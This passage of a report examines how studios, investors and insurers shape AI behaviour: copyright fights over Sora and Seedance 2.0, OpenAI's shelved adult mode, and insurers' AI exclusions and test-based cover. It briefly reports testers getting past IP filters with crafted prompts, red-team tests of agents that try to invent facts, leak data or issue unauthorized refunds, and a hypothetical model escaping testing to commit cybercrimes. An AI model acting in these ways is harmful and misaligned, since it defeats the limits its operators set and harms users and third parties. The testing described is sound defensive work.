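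Hollywood doesn't seem to have shut Sora down. It may have contributed indirectly, because playing with famous characters was one of the app's most popular uses and downloads had fallen 45 percent by January. But people also tire of new apps, and the two effects can't be separated using the published figures. The closure came in the same week that OpenAI shelved its planned adult mode for ChatGPT, and it ended the opt-in policy's use in the Sora app after about six months.

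### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in China on February 12, 2026. The Decoder reported that users quickly made videos of a fistfight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt and a lightsaber duel between Darth Vader and Deadpool. Mann (2026), in *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*, reported that within a day Rivkin had accused ByteDance of using American works "on a massive scale" and told it to stop.

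Disney sent the first of the studios' letters, accusing ByteDance of supplying Seedance 2.0 with a "pirated library" of Disney's characters and treating them like "free public domain clip art". Paramount Skydance also sent a letter, and on February 16 ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted that ByteDance gave no details. Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and Sony sent letters too.

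Warner said AI companies follow a familiar pattern of violating copyright to attract attention, then adding safeguards once lawyers get involved, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026). Sora 2's first week fits that pattern, though OpenAI may not have intended it.

On February 20 the MPA sent its own letter, its first to a major AI firm. It said it needed "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until February 27 to confirm in writing what specific steps it had taken, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. The MPA gave examples of infringing videos but apparently left ByteDance to work out which filters would satisfy it.

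In mid-March TechNode (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance had paused the model's international launch after the copyright disputes. ByteDance's lawyers were looking for legal problems and its engineers were adding safeguards, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). On March 17 two US senators published a letter telling ByteDance to shut the model down and calling its promises a "delay tactic" (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, 2026). News of the pause was out by March 15, so the senators' public demand probably did not cause it.

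The pause didn't last long. Later in March ByteDance began offering Seedance 2.0 to paying users of CapCut, its video editor, in seven countries in Southeast Asia and Latin America. It added Japan on March 31 and the United States on April 7, less than eight weeks after the launch in China. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes the safeguards:

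- Users can't make videos from pictures or footage that contain real faces.
- Filters block the unauthorized use of intellectual property, and rightsholders can work with CapCut to improve them.
- An invisible watermark helps ByteDance identify videos made with the model, even after someone has edited them or posted them elsewhere.

Anyone can check CapCut's block on faces by uploading a selfie, but its promise about intellectual property is much vaguer, because it doesn't list the characters it blocks or explain how a user could show that a use was lawful. The Next Web reported on March 31 that testers could still use clever prompts to produce figures that strongly suggested a real person or a protected character.

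The safeguards also depend on where people use the model. DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes the block on faces and characters as a feature of CapCut. ByteDance also sold access to the model through its cloud services, and other companies resold it, one of them for 30 cents per second of video. It is unclear whether those sellers applied the same filters. xAI had a similar problem when its own apps refused to undress people but an independent app using its technology still did so.

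Disney had accused ByteDance of training the model on its characters without permission. A filter doesn't resolve that complaint, because it only stops the model from generating those characters for users. ByteDance has not disclosed its training data or announced any plan to retrain the model without the studios' films.

On August 17, 2026, the MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and ByteDance's image model, Seedream. It covers models offered through TikTok, TikTok's US joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). According to the announcement, the newer versions, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, have better protections. Rivkin, who had accused ByteDance of mass infringement six months earlier, praised "constructive engagement" with the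 company.

IIPLA notes that the agreement's specific terms are not public, so nobody outside the two organizations can tell what ByteDance has to do under it. Neither side announced a license, a payment or an independent check on the filters. The agreement doesn't establish whether Seedance 2.0 broke the law. Atlas Cloud, which has a commercial interest in the model, counted no lawsuits over it five months after launch. The agreement made a lawsuit from the studios less likely.

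The studios probably caused most of the delay and the blocks on famous characters. But ByteDance would have needed something like the watermarks anyway, because the EU's AI Act was due to require machine-readable marks on AI-generated material from August 2026. Japan had also opened an investigation into videos of anime characters.

### Speed and precision

| | Character.AI | Sora 2 | Seedance 2.0 |
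|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Stop using Disney's characters and confirm it in writing | Prevent infringing videos; enforce consent for likenesses | Stop infringing and list the steps taken by February 27 |
| First response | Characters removed about a week after the letter | New policy announced within four days of launch | Safeguards promised four days after launch, described in March |
| Published rule | None specific to Disney's characters | Altman's post and joint statements | CapCut's list of safeguards |
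| Later history | Company says characters gone; no full outside check | App closed after about six months | Safeguards expanded; agreement signed in August 2026 |

Disney's letter to Character.AI got the fastest complete response because the company could simply search for names on a list and delete the results. OpenAI and ByteDance had to stop their models from generating Darth Vader even when a prompt only described a tall man in a black helmet who breathes heavily. A filter strict enough to catch every such prompt would also block many innocent ones, as users found in Sora's second week.

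A vague demand can also lead a developer to concede more than a precise one would. ByteDance didn't know exactly what would satisfy the MPA, so it had a reason to do more than the law required. Card processors have the same effect on merchants when they enforce rules about brand damage. But a studio has to point to a legal right, and a developer that disputes the claim can ask a court to decide. Valve had no comparable way to test whether a legal game had damaged Mastercard's goodwill.

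### The studios' reply, and who was left out

The studios say that copyright law already requires permission and that their letters only ask companies to obey it, so they don't accept that they are making rules for AI. Rivkin said after Sora 2's launch that "well-established copyright law" applied, and he used almost the same words about ByteDance. On this view, an opt-out system is absurd, because an AI company needs permission before it uses a character, just as a shop needs Disney's permission before it sells Mickey Mouse T-shirts.

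This is a strong argument about near-exact copies of famous characters in a commercial product, and Herrera's conclusions support much of it for chatbots. It is weaker when a studio applies it to everything a character might appear in. Copyright law requires permission unless a defense applies, and fair use is an important defense. The studio has no reason to mention fair use in its letter, and the developer has little reason to defend it for a user paying $20 a month.

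Users with a good fair-use claim are therefore the easiest people to leave out. Someone who wants to make a short parody of *Frozen* can't negotiate with Disney, and had no part in the MPA's negotiations with ByteDance. The user could still draw the parody by hand and publish it, so the filter isn't censorship in the way a court order would be. But it takes the tool away from the people who couldn't have made the film without it. A developer could let users explain why a blocked request is lawful, but it would have to pay people to judge parodies and would take on legal risk each time it approved one.

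Small creators want the protection that studios get, but they have a harder time getting it. OpenAI contacted studios and talent agencies before it launched Sora 2, while smaller creators may have been "left in the dark", as Barkin puts it. An illustrator with one popular comic character could fill in the same form as Disney, but only if she knew it existed. The move toward opt-in helped in principle, since owners no longer had to act first. But a filter has to recognize a character to block it, and OpenAI promised to block "well-known" characters, which probably doesn't include one with 5,000 readers. The illustrator could also send a cease-and-desist letter, but OpenAI would know that she was unlikely to spend millions on a lawsuit.

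People without a union or an agency are in a similar position when someone uses their faces. OpenAI's opt-in rule covered everyone, and Cranston's complaint presumably improved enforcement for others too. But Cranston had fans who noticed the videos, a union that took up his case and agencies that OpenAI wanted as partners. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, said even rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material. An ordinary person may never learn that a former partner has made a video of her.

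ByteDance's block on real faces protects private individuals better than a filter trained on celebrities would, because CapCut doesn't need to know who they are. It is also a much blunter rule, since it stops people from animating photos of themselves or of consenting relatives. The studios had complained about their stars and characters, but the resulting safeguard also protects strangers. CapCut described the restriction as part of the "initial rollout", so it may not last. If ByteDance replaces it with a system that recognizes only famous people, the signatories of the August agreement will have little reason to object.

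## Investors, staff and OpenAI's shelved adult mode

In October 2025 Altman promised that verified adults would soon get erotica from ChatGPT. OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice and put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026, before the public had used it. The cause is harder to establish than in the disputes with studios and card companies, because no outside party published a demand. Press reports describe objections from investors, staff and advisers, as well as technical problems and a change in business strategy.

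### From promise to indefinite hold

In May 2024 OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer sexual and other explicit material "in age-appropriate contexts", according to Michigan Public (2024), but it ruled out deepfakes. In August 2025 Altman told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", which might increase growth but conflict with its long-term goals.

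Altman announced the opposite course on X on October 14, promising "erotica for verified adults" in December. The businessman Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, criticized the plan. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The announcement also surprised OpenAI's employees. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of experts to advise it on well-being and AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

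In December Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to put the core ChatGPT product first, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. That month an OpenAI executive moved the launch of adult mode to the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company postponed it again without setting a new date. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* reported that OpenAI still wanted to release the feature but said this would "take more time".

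In mid-March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI hoped to launch adult mode in about a month, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. The first version would produce only text, which a spokeswoman described as "smut rather than pornography". Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the project was on hold indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this to the newspaper but told the news agency AFP that it had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

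Nothing suggests that OpenAI has revived the plan. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that ChatGPT still restricted erotica and adult mode had no launch date. In November, OpenAI's help page on age checks described a version of ChatGPT for teenagers but did not mention an adult mode.

### The reported causes

Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the two newspapers. The Next Web reported that two people told the *Financial Times* some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* adds that Grok's sexual deepfakes had alarmed investors.

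Their concern makes financial sense. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* put OpenAI's value at $730 billion. A scandal that cut that by 1 percent would cost investors $7.3 billion. If adult mode had a one-in-ten chance of causing such a scandal, it would have to add $730 million to OpenAI's value to offset the expected loss. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue, but OpenAI has published no estimate of the gains.

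Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. One senior employee left over it and told the *Financial Times* that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, had raised concerns before OpenAI dismissed her. TechRadar reported that the company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and cited an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". That dispute is unresolved. OpenAI was still preparing to launch adult mode after dismissing her.

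The well-being council opposed the plan unanimously in January. Its eight members warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the material. One of them, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead. The council could advise the company but apparently couldn't stop a launch, so its objection may have had more effect once the press reported it.

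Engineers had a different problem. They had trained OpenAI's models to avoid sexual material, and now had to train them to write some kinds but not others. The Next Web reported that when engineers used data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which proved hard to filter out. This problem is a good explanation for a delay but a weaker one for an indefinite hold, unless OpenAI had concluded that the feature wasn't worth the work.

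OpenAI said it shelved adult mode because it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, on which there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". It also wanted to focus on its main products and drop "side quests", including Sora, whose closure it announced the same week.

### What a 12 percent error means

OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as the times of day they are active, how they use ChatGPT, how old the account is and the age they gave. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that this system had at one point mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. The number of minors with access to adult mode would then be

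A = M × e

where M is the number of minors using ChatGPT and e the share whom the system takes for adults. With these figures, A is 12 million a week.

The calculation assumes that the 12 percent rate applied to all minors, that it had not improved by the launch, and that anyone the system classified as an adult could use adult mode. But OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that teenagers who give their real age when they sign up get extra protections automatically. If half of the 100 million gave their real age, and the system classified 12 percent of the rest as adults, 6 million would have access. The error rate might be higher among the rest, though, because they would have lied about their age and the system uses stated age as evidence.

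Those 6 million minors with access might not all try the feature. If one in ten did, 600,000 would have sexual conversations with ChatGPT, which is a twentieth of the headline figure but still a great many children.

OpenAI said its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Some reports are unclear about what the error rate measures. The Next Web describes it as roughly one in ten *users* misclassified, which would include adults whom the system took for teenagers. Mistaking adults for teenagers annoys the adults but does not expose children to erotica. OpenAI can reduce the more dangerous error, mistaking teenagers for adults, by treating more doubtful accounts as teenagers' accounts, but it would then misclassify more adults.

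Adults whom ChatGPT misclassifies can already prove their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, with a live selfie or a government ID, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI could also have required this stricter check from everyone who wanted erotica, so that a 15-year-old whom the prediction system had missed would still have had to get past Persona.

Altman's phrase "verified adults" suggests a check of this kind, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI was relying on age prediction instead. Many adults would presumably dislike sending a company a photo of their face to read a sex scene, even though Persona deletes the photo within seven days. So the 12 percent figure is a strong argument against relying on prediction, but not against adult mode itself.

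### Whether investors decided it

Some later reports made the investors' role sound more certain than the evidence allowed. The Next Web and heise online both retold the *Financial Times* story. The Next Web wrote that the investors' objection "may have been" the decisive one, and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* said that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were "reportedly decisive". Engadget, covering the same story, listed the investors' concerns among several others without ranking them.

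Investors likely objected before OpenAI decided to shelve adult mode, though the reports don't date their objections. It is doubtful that those objections were the deciding cause, because OpenAI also had unsolved problems with training and age prediction and probably wouldn't have been ready to launch anyway.

| Reported cause | When it arose | Why it may not have been decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' doubts | Undated; Grok's deepfakes spread from late December | No reported threat to withhold money |
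| Staff objections | Before the March hold | OpenAI kept working on the feature despite them |
| Advisers' opposition | January | OpenAI said it would go ahead anyway |
| Age-prediction errors | Reported in March | OpenAI could have required an identity check |
| Training difficulties | Undated | They explain a delay better than an indefinite hold |
| Retreat to core products | From the December memo | It doesn't explain the call for long-term research |

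The Grok scandal can't have caused the first delay, as one version of the investor story has it, because that delay came in December, before the scandal took off. The advisers' warning can't have been enough by itself to stop the project, since OpenAI carried on for about two months afterwards. In mid-March it still planned to launch, but by the end of the month it had shelved the project and announced Sora's closure.

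The retreat to core products is therefore the best single explanation for the timing of the final decision. The other problems probably made adult mode easier to give up. But investors may also have influenced the retreat. According to The Next Web, the *Financial Times* reported that investors were more interested in a "super app" combining ChatGPT with coding assistants. Their preference for that product may have affected adult mode more than their distaste for erotica did.

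No report describes an investor threatening to withhold money or demanding a particular rule. A company that depends on raising capital may not need an explicit threat, since it knows it will have to ask the same investors for money again. Still, shareholders routinely ask companies awkward questions, and on the public evidence the pressure on OpenAI was much milder than the ultimatum Civitai described.

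Public law also contributed to the investors' worries about OpenAI's reputation, which were partly about what courts and regulators would do. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and in the week of the hold it listed them in a document for investors as one of the main risks to its business. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children. Several states had passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for adult material.

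### Caution, or a veto that users can't see

The case for the hold is that OpenAI stopped before anyone was hurt. xAI restricted Grok only after it had made millions of sexualized images, whereas OpenAI eventually listened to people who had foreseen a problem. Later evidence supports their concern about minors. In October 2026, Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had found OpenAI's promised protections for teenagers were not working as described. Adding erotica for adults while the teenage version was failing would have been reckless.

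The advisers' concern about emotional dependence is harder to settle, because adults can become dependent too, so age checks wouldn't remove the risk. But withholding erotica doesn't prevent attachment. In a September 2025 survey of 1,012 American adults by Vantage Point Counseling Services, nearly one in three said they had already had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Research could show whether explicit conversations make such attachments more harmful, but OpenAI is right that little evidence exists yet.

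On the other reading, a few people withdrew a lawful product from adults who had no way to appeal the decision. Adults can buy erotic novels without an investor's approval. The investors who objected remain unnamed and, as far as the public record shows, never had to explain themselves to users.

OpenAI publishes rules when it chooses to. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the week OpenAI shelved adult mode, called for "a clear public framework" for how AI should behave. Yet OpenAI announced no rule on adult mode, and most people learned of the hold from a newspaper. In a thread on OpenAI's own forum titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one user had asked ChatGPT about the December launch and was told that explicit content would never return. ChatGPT is not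 a reliable source on OpenAI's plans, but users had few better ones.

OpenAI's decision to delay adult mode was sensible, given the state of the age checks. Leaving the delay open-ended is harder to defend, because OpenAI has not said what error rate in those checks it would accept or what its research would have to find before it reconsidered. Publishing those conditions would have let users and critics debate them and made it harder for investors to block the feature merely because it was embarrassing.

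Demand for AI erotica has not gone away. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios she expects large AI companies to stay out of the business and smaller ones to build "the equivalent of an OnlyFans". If she is right, some of the people OpenAI turned away will have erotic conversations on services with less to lose from a scandal, and perhaps with weaker age checks.

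## Insurers: exclusions and conditions of cover

Companies often insure against the kind of lawsuit that worried OpenAI's investors. An insurer that has to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to care how the system behaves. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. A few firms offer cover for AI agents that pass a set of tests. But there is hardly any public evidence that an insurer has changed what a deployed model does.

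### How an insurer can steer a customer

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to issue refunds and wants insurance against its mistakes. The insurer can refuse, or agree only if the retailer caps refunds at $200 and has a person approve anything larger. It can charge less if those limits are in place. It can set a deductible, so that the retailer pays part of each loss itself. It can audit the agent during the year. After a loss, it can investigate and refuse to pay if the retailer dropped the limits it had promised. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes all of these methods and adds that insurers sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

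The retailer can also go to another insurer or run the agent uninsured, unless a customer, a lender or the law requires cover. An insurer is therefore much less of a chokepoint than Visa or Apple.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because it has less reason to prevent a loss it expects someone else to pay for. Economists call this moral hazard, and it can get worse the more a policy pays out. An insurer reduces harm overall only if its conditions prevent more harm than this loss of care causes.

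That is possible because many companies aren't careful enough to begin with. A firm is judgment-proof if it doesn't own enough to pay for the harm it might cause. If a court orders a firm with $50 million to pay $500 million, the victims get $50 million at most, so the firm has no financial reason to worry about the other $450 million.

For whoever has to pay for an accident, a precaution is worth

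B = (p₀ − p₁) × min(L, A)

where p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of the accident without and with the precaution, L is the loss, and A is the most that the party can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The firm with $50 million gains only $0.25 million from it, so it won't spend the money. An insurer liable for the whole loss gains $2.5 million.

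The insurer can use its premium to persuade the firm to take the precaution. Leaving aside overheads and profit, it needs to charge $5 million a year without the precaution and $2.5 million with it. An insured firm would then spend $1 million on the precaution to save $2.5 million in premiums.

But the firm has little reason to buy the policy. Without insurance, it expects to lose only $0.5 million a year, because bankruptcy protects it from the rest. So Trout thinks a judgment-proof firm will buy enough insurance only if the law requires it. Trout cites research on environmental damage that found firms behave this way and that compulsory insurance can help.

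The effect also disappears if the insurer can't tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. The insurer then has to charge the same premium either way, so a fully insured firm gains nothing by spending the $1 million. The precaution was worth $0.25 million to the firm when it had no insurance, so the policy has given it less reason to be careful. A deductible can't fix this, because it would have to reach $200 million before the precaution paid for itself, and the firm has only $50 million.

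Insurers have a serious problem with AI because a system can change after they test it. A developer can rewrite a system prompt overnight, as xAI's staff did, or replace the model altogether, so an insurer that tested an agent in March may be covering a rather different one in April. The sprinklers that a fire insurer inspects, by contrast, will probably still be there a month later.

### The three standard exclusions

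Until recently, most business insurance didn't mention AI and so covered many AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers were in the same position with hacking about twenty years ago, and responded by excluding it from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. General liability insurance pays when someone sues a business over an injury, damaged property, or certain other wrongs such as defamation. In January 2026 three optional ISO exclusions became available, which Insurance Journal describes using Verisk's own summaries:

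| Form | Where an insurer can add it | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability policies | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability policies | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements, so a business that publishes AI-written marketing would notice the loss of that cover first.

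All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents. The words "arising out of" could matter more than the definition. If a builder used AI for only one cost estimate, and that estimate contributed to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim under CG 40 47, as Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

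Courts may limit how broadly insurers can apply AI exclusions. The law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* notes that judges generally read exclusions narrowly and in the policyholder's favor. No leading case has yet tested the AI exclusions.

The insurer Berkley wrote its own, broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. It applies to anyone's use of AI and to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. Its definition of AI includes systems that make predictions or recommendations, so an email spam filter would probably count.

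Insurers could charge more to cover AI instead of excluding it, but they have few past losses to base a price on, and many losses could occur at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

The danger is greater when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay for about ten a year and almost never for more than 20. If all 1,000 companies rely on one model that fails for all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $1 billion on hand.

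### What the filings show

Insurers must generally file new policy wording with state regulators, so these exclusions are on public record. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and Minnesota was the only state without any. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions.

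That last detail comes from Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), but the count doesn't support the headline because the 2,369 figure refers to filings rather than policies. An insurer could file an exclusion in 40 states and never use it, or add one filed exclusion to 50,000 policies. The Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters may use only for risky customers.

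Nobody seems to know how many policies carry an AI exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, predicted that 95 percent would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells replacement cover, so it benefits if customers believe this. In September 2026, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026).

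Insurers can also reduce cover without adding a conspicuous exclusion. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that they may narrow a definition, revise the basic policy form or ask new questions in the application. A customer might discover the change only after making a claim.

The filing process gives insurers' rules more public scrutiny than Mastercard's goodwill clause got. State regulators have rejected AI exclusions for being too broad, for failing to define generative AI and for conflicting with new state AI laws, but rejections are rare. The Big "I" cites figures from Insuraviews, which analyzes filings, showing that regulators had approved just over 41 percent by late April and rejected less than 1 percent. The rest were presumably still pending.

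In the same data, seven insurers made more than 60 percent of the generative AI filings. An Insuraviews presenter called this "a coordinated market adjustment". Much the same pattern would appear if many insurers used one company's standard wording without any agreement among them. Either way, a customer who wants to avoid the exclusion has fewer insurers to choose from.

Customers have some bargaining power. Jones Day advises them to ask the insurer to remove the exclusion or limit it to certain uses, and an insurer that refuses may lose their business. A large company with its own risk managers can negotiate this at every renewal, while a small builder depends on its broker to read the forms.

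### Why an exclusion is a poor way to steer AI

An exclusion returns the risk to the policyholder. This removes the moral hazard, but also the insurer's reason to make the policyholder careful. The firm in the example would again gain only $0.25 million from a precaution that costs $1 million, so it wouldn't take it.

An AI company without liability insurance would be worse off, and so would the people it harmed. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to people who win compensation for injuries. Someone hurt by a small, uninsured company's AI system may win in court and then find that the company can't pay.

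A blanket exclusion treats every generative model alike. A company that chooses a well-tested model and checks its output gets no more cover than one that lets the cheapest chatbot give medical advice. The exclusion therefore gives customers a reason to use less AI or to ask suppliers to promise compensation, but not to choose a safer model.

Some businesses may have to use less AI. Construction contracts often require insurance, and the broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that contractors with the new exclusion could breach those terms without realizing it. Trades Coverage found no replacement policy for these contractors from insurers licensed in their states. A contractor that can't get the exclusion removed might have to stop using an AI estimating tool or lose a client.

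The Insuraviews presenters expect some insurers to start restoring cover for AI use if the customer discloses it and lets them audit it. That would give companies a reason to keep records and accept limits on their AI systems.

The three ISO forms also apply mainly to businesses that use AI. A developer sued over its model's output is more likely to rely on technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in technology products and services. Fenwick reports that some insurers now exclude AI output from these policies too, while others are adding explicit cover for specified AI risks. Losing this cover gives a developer a direct reason to change its model, but only if the insurer says which change would restore the cover.

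### Cover that depends on tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has gone furthest in setting such conditions. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents, which can answer questions and also take actions such as changing a booking.

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 more specific controls, 65 of them mandatory, as Limebear explains in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. The requirements cover privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks:

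1. AIUC and the company decide which agent to certify and look for gaps in its safeguards.
2. The company fixes the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the live system with thousands of simulated attempts to make it invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or produce harmful output.
4. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate, which lasts a year.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. This partly solves the problem of precautions that an insurer can't see, though a developer could still change an agent the day after a test.

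Some of these controls directly limit what an agent may do. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses the example of an agent that tries to issue an unauthorized refund. AIUC-1 requires the company to restrict which tools the agent can use, cap the size or frequency of its transactions, and record each action. A tester then tries to make the agent break those limits. Other controls cover what the agent says, including offensive content, deception and high-risk advice. LatticeFlow's summary of the controls lists one for flagging high-risk output so that a person can review it.

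AIUC also told the Financial Stability Board that a change to the model, its prompt or its tools should trigger a new assessment of whatever the change affects. An insurer that enforced this would deal well with the March and April problem, as long as customers reported their changes.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, is the first known buyer of a policy based on AIUC-1. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) dates the policy to February 2026 and says it covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements. Despite the title, it wasn't the first AI insurance, since the Big "I" had already described AI cover from Munich Re and Armilla. ElevenLabs claims only to be the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy for voice agents. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk.

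Conflicts of interest weaken the certificate, as the security specialist Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also accredits the auditors. The company seeking a certificate chooses one of these auditors and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings.

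AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is a fair point, and the rating agencies had no comparable stake. But traditional insurers back AIUC's policies, so the strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. If the insurers would pay most of a claim, AIUC could profit from certifying too many agents, at least until the insurers noticed.

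Other insurers ask for less. Testudo promised cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits". That will appeal to customers, but it means Testudo knows less about their precautions. It also declined to insure AI developers or companies that modify models, so it has no direct leverage over the people who decide how a model behaves.

The market for AI insurance is still growing. The insurer CFC added express AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026 (Recamara, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*, 2026). Cowbell launched a policy for small businesses that use AI agents in November (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). But Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers, said most companies haven't bought AI insurance (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026).

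### The argument over regulation by insurance

According to Trout, insurance reduces harm only if two conditions are met. First, something must be making companies less careful than they should be, such as limited assets, competition or overconfidence. Second, the insurer must be able to correct it, which depends on the kind of customer and risk, the kind of insurer, and how insurers compete.

Trout thinks insurance is most promising for rare disasters that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. If a power tool injures its owner, other buyers may avoid the brand, so the manufacturer already has a reason to make it safe. People who live near a nuclear plant can't punish its operator by buying from someone else. Trout's AI equivalent is a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes.

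Leading AI developers would not be judgment-proof for ordinary claims. OpenAI, worth $730 billion in March 2026, would bear the whole $500 million loss in the earlier example, so it would have good reason to pay for the precaution. Its assets would run short only in a much larger disaster. But Trout argues that competition for customers and founders' optimism may make even rich developers careless about such disasters.

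Insurers have less scope to act on small, frequent harms, such as Trout's example of a model that reproduces someone's copyrighted material. If Trout is right, insurers will have the least influence over the kind of behavior that film studios changed by sending a few letters.

Trout works for AIUC, which would probably benefit if more developers had to buy insurance. The Centre for the Governance of AI and another nonprofit, not AIUC, funded the research. The conclusion is also less convenient for AIUC than one might expect, because Trout doubts that the market will produce the right kind of insurance by itself. He proposes a law requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it alone owns.

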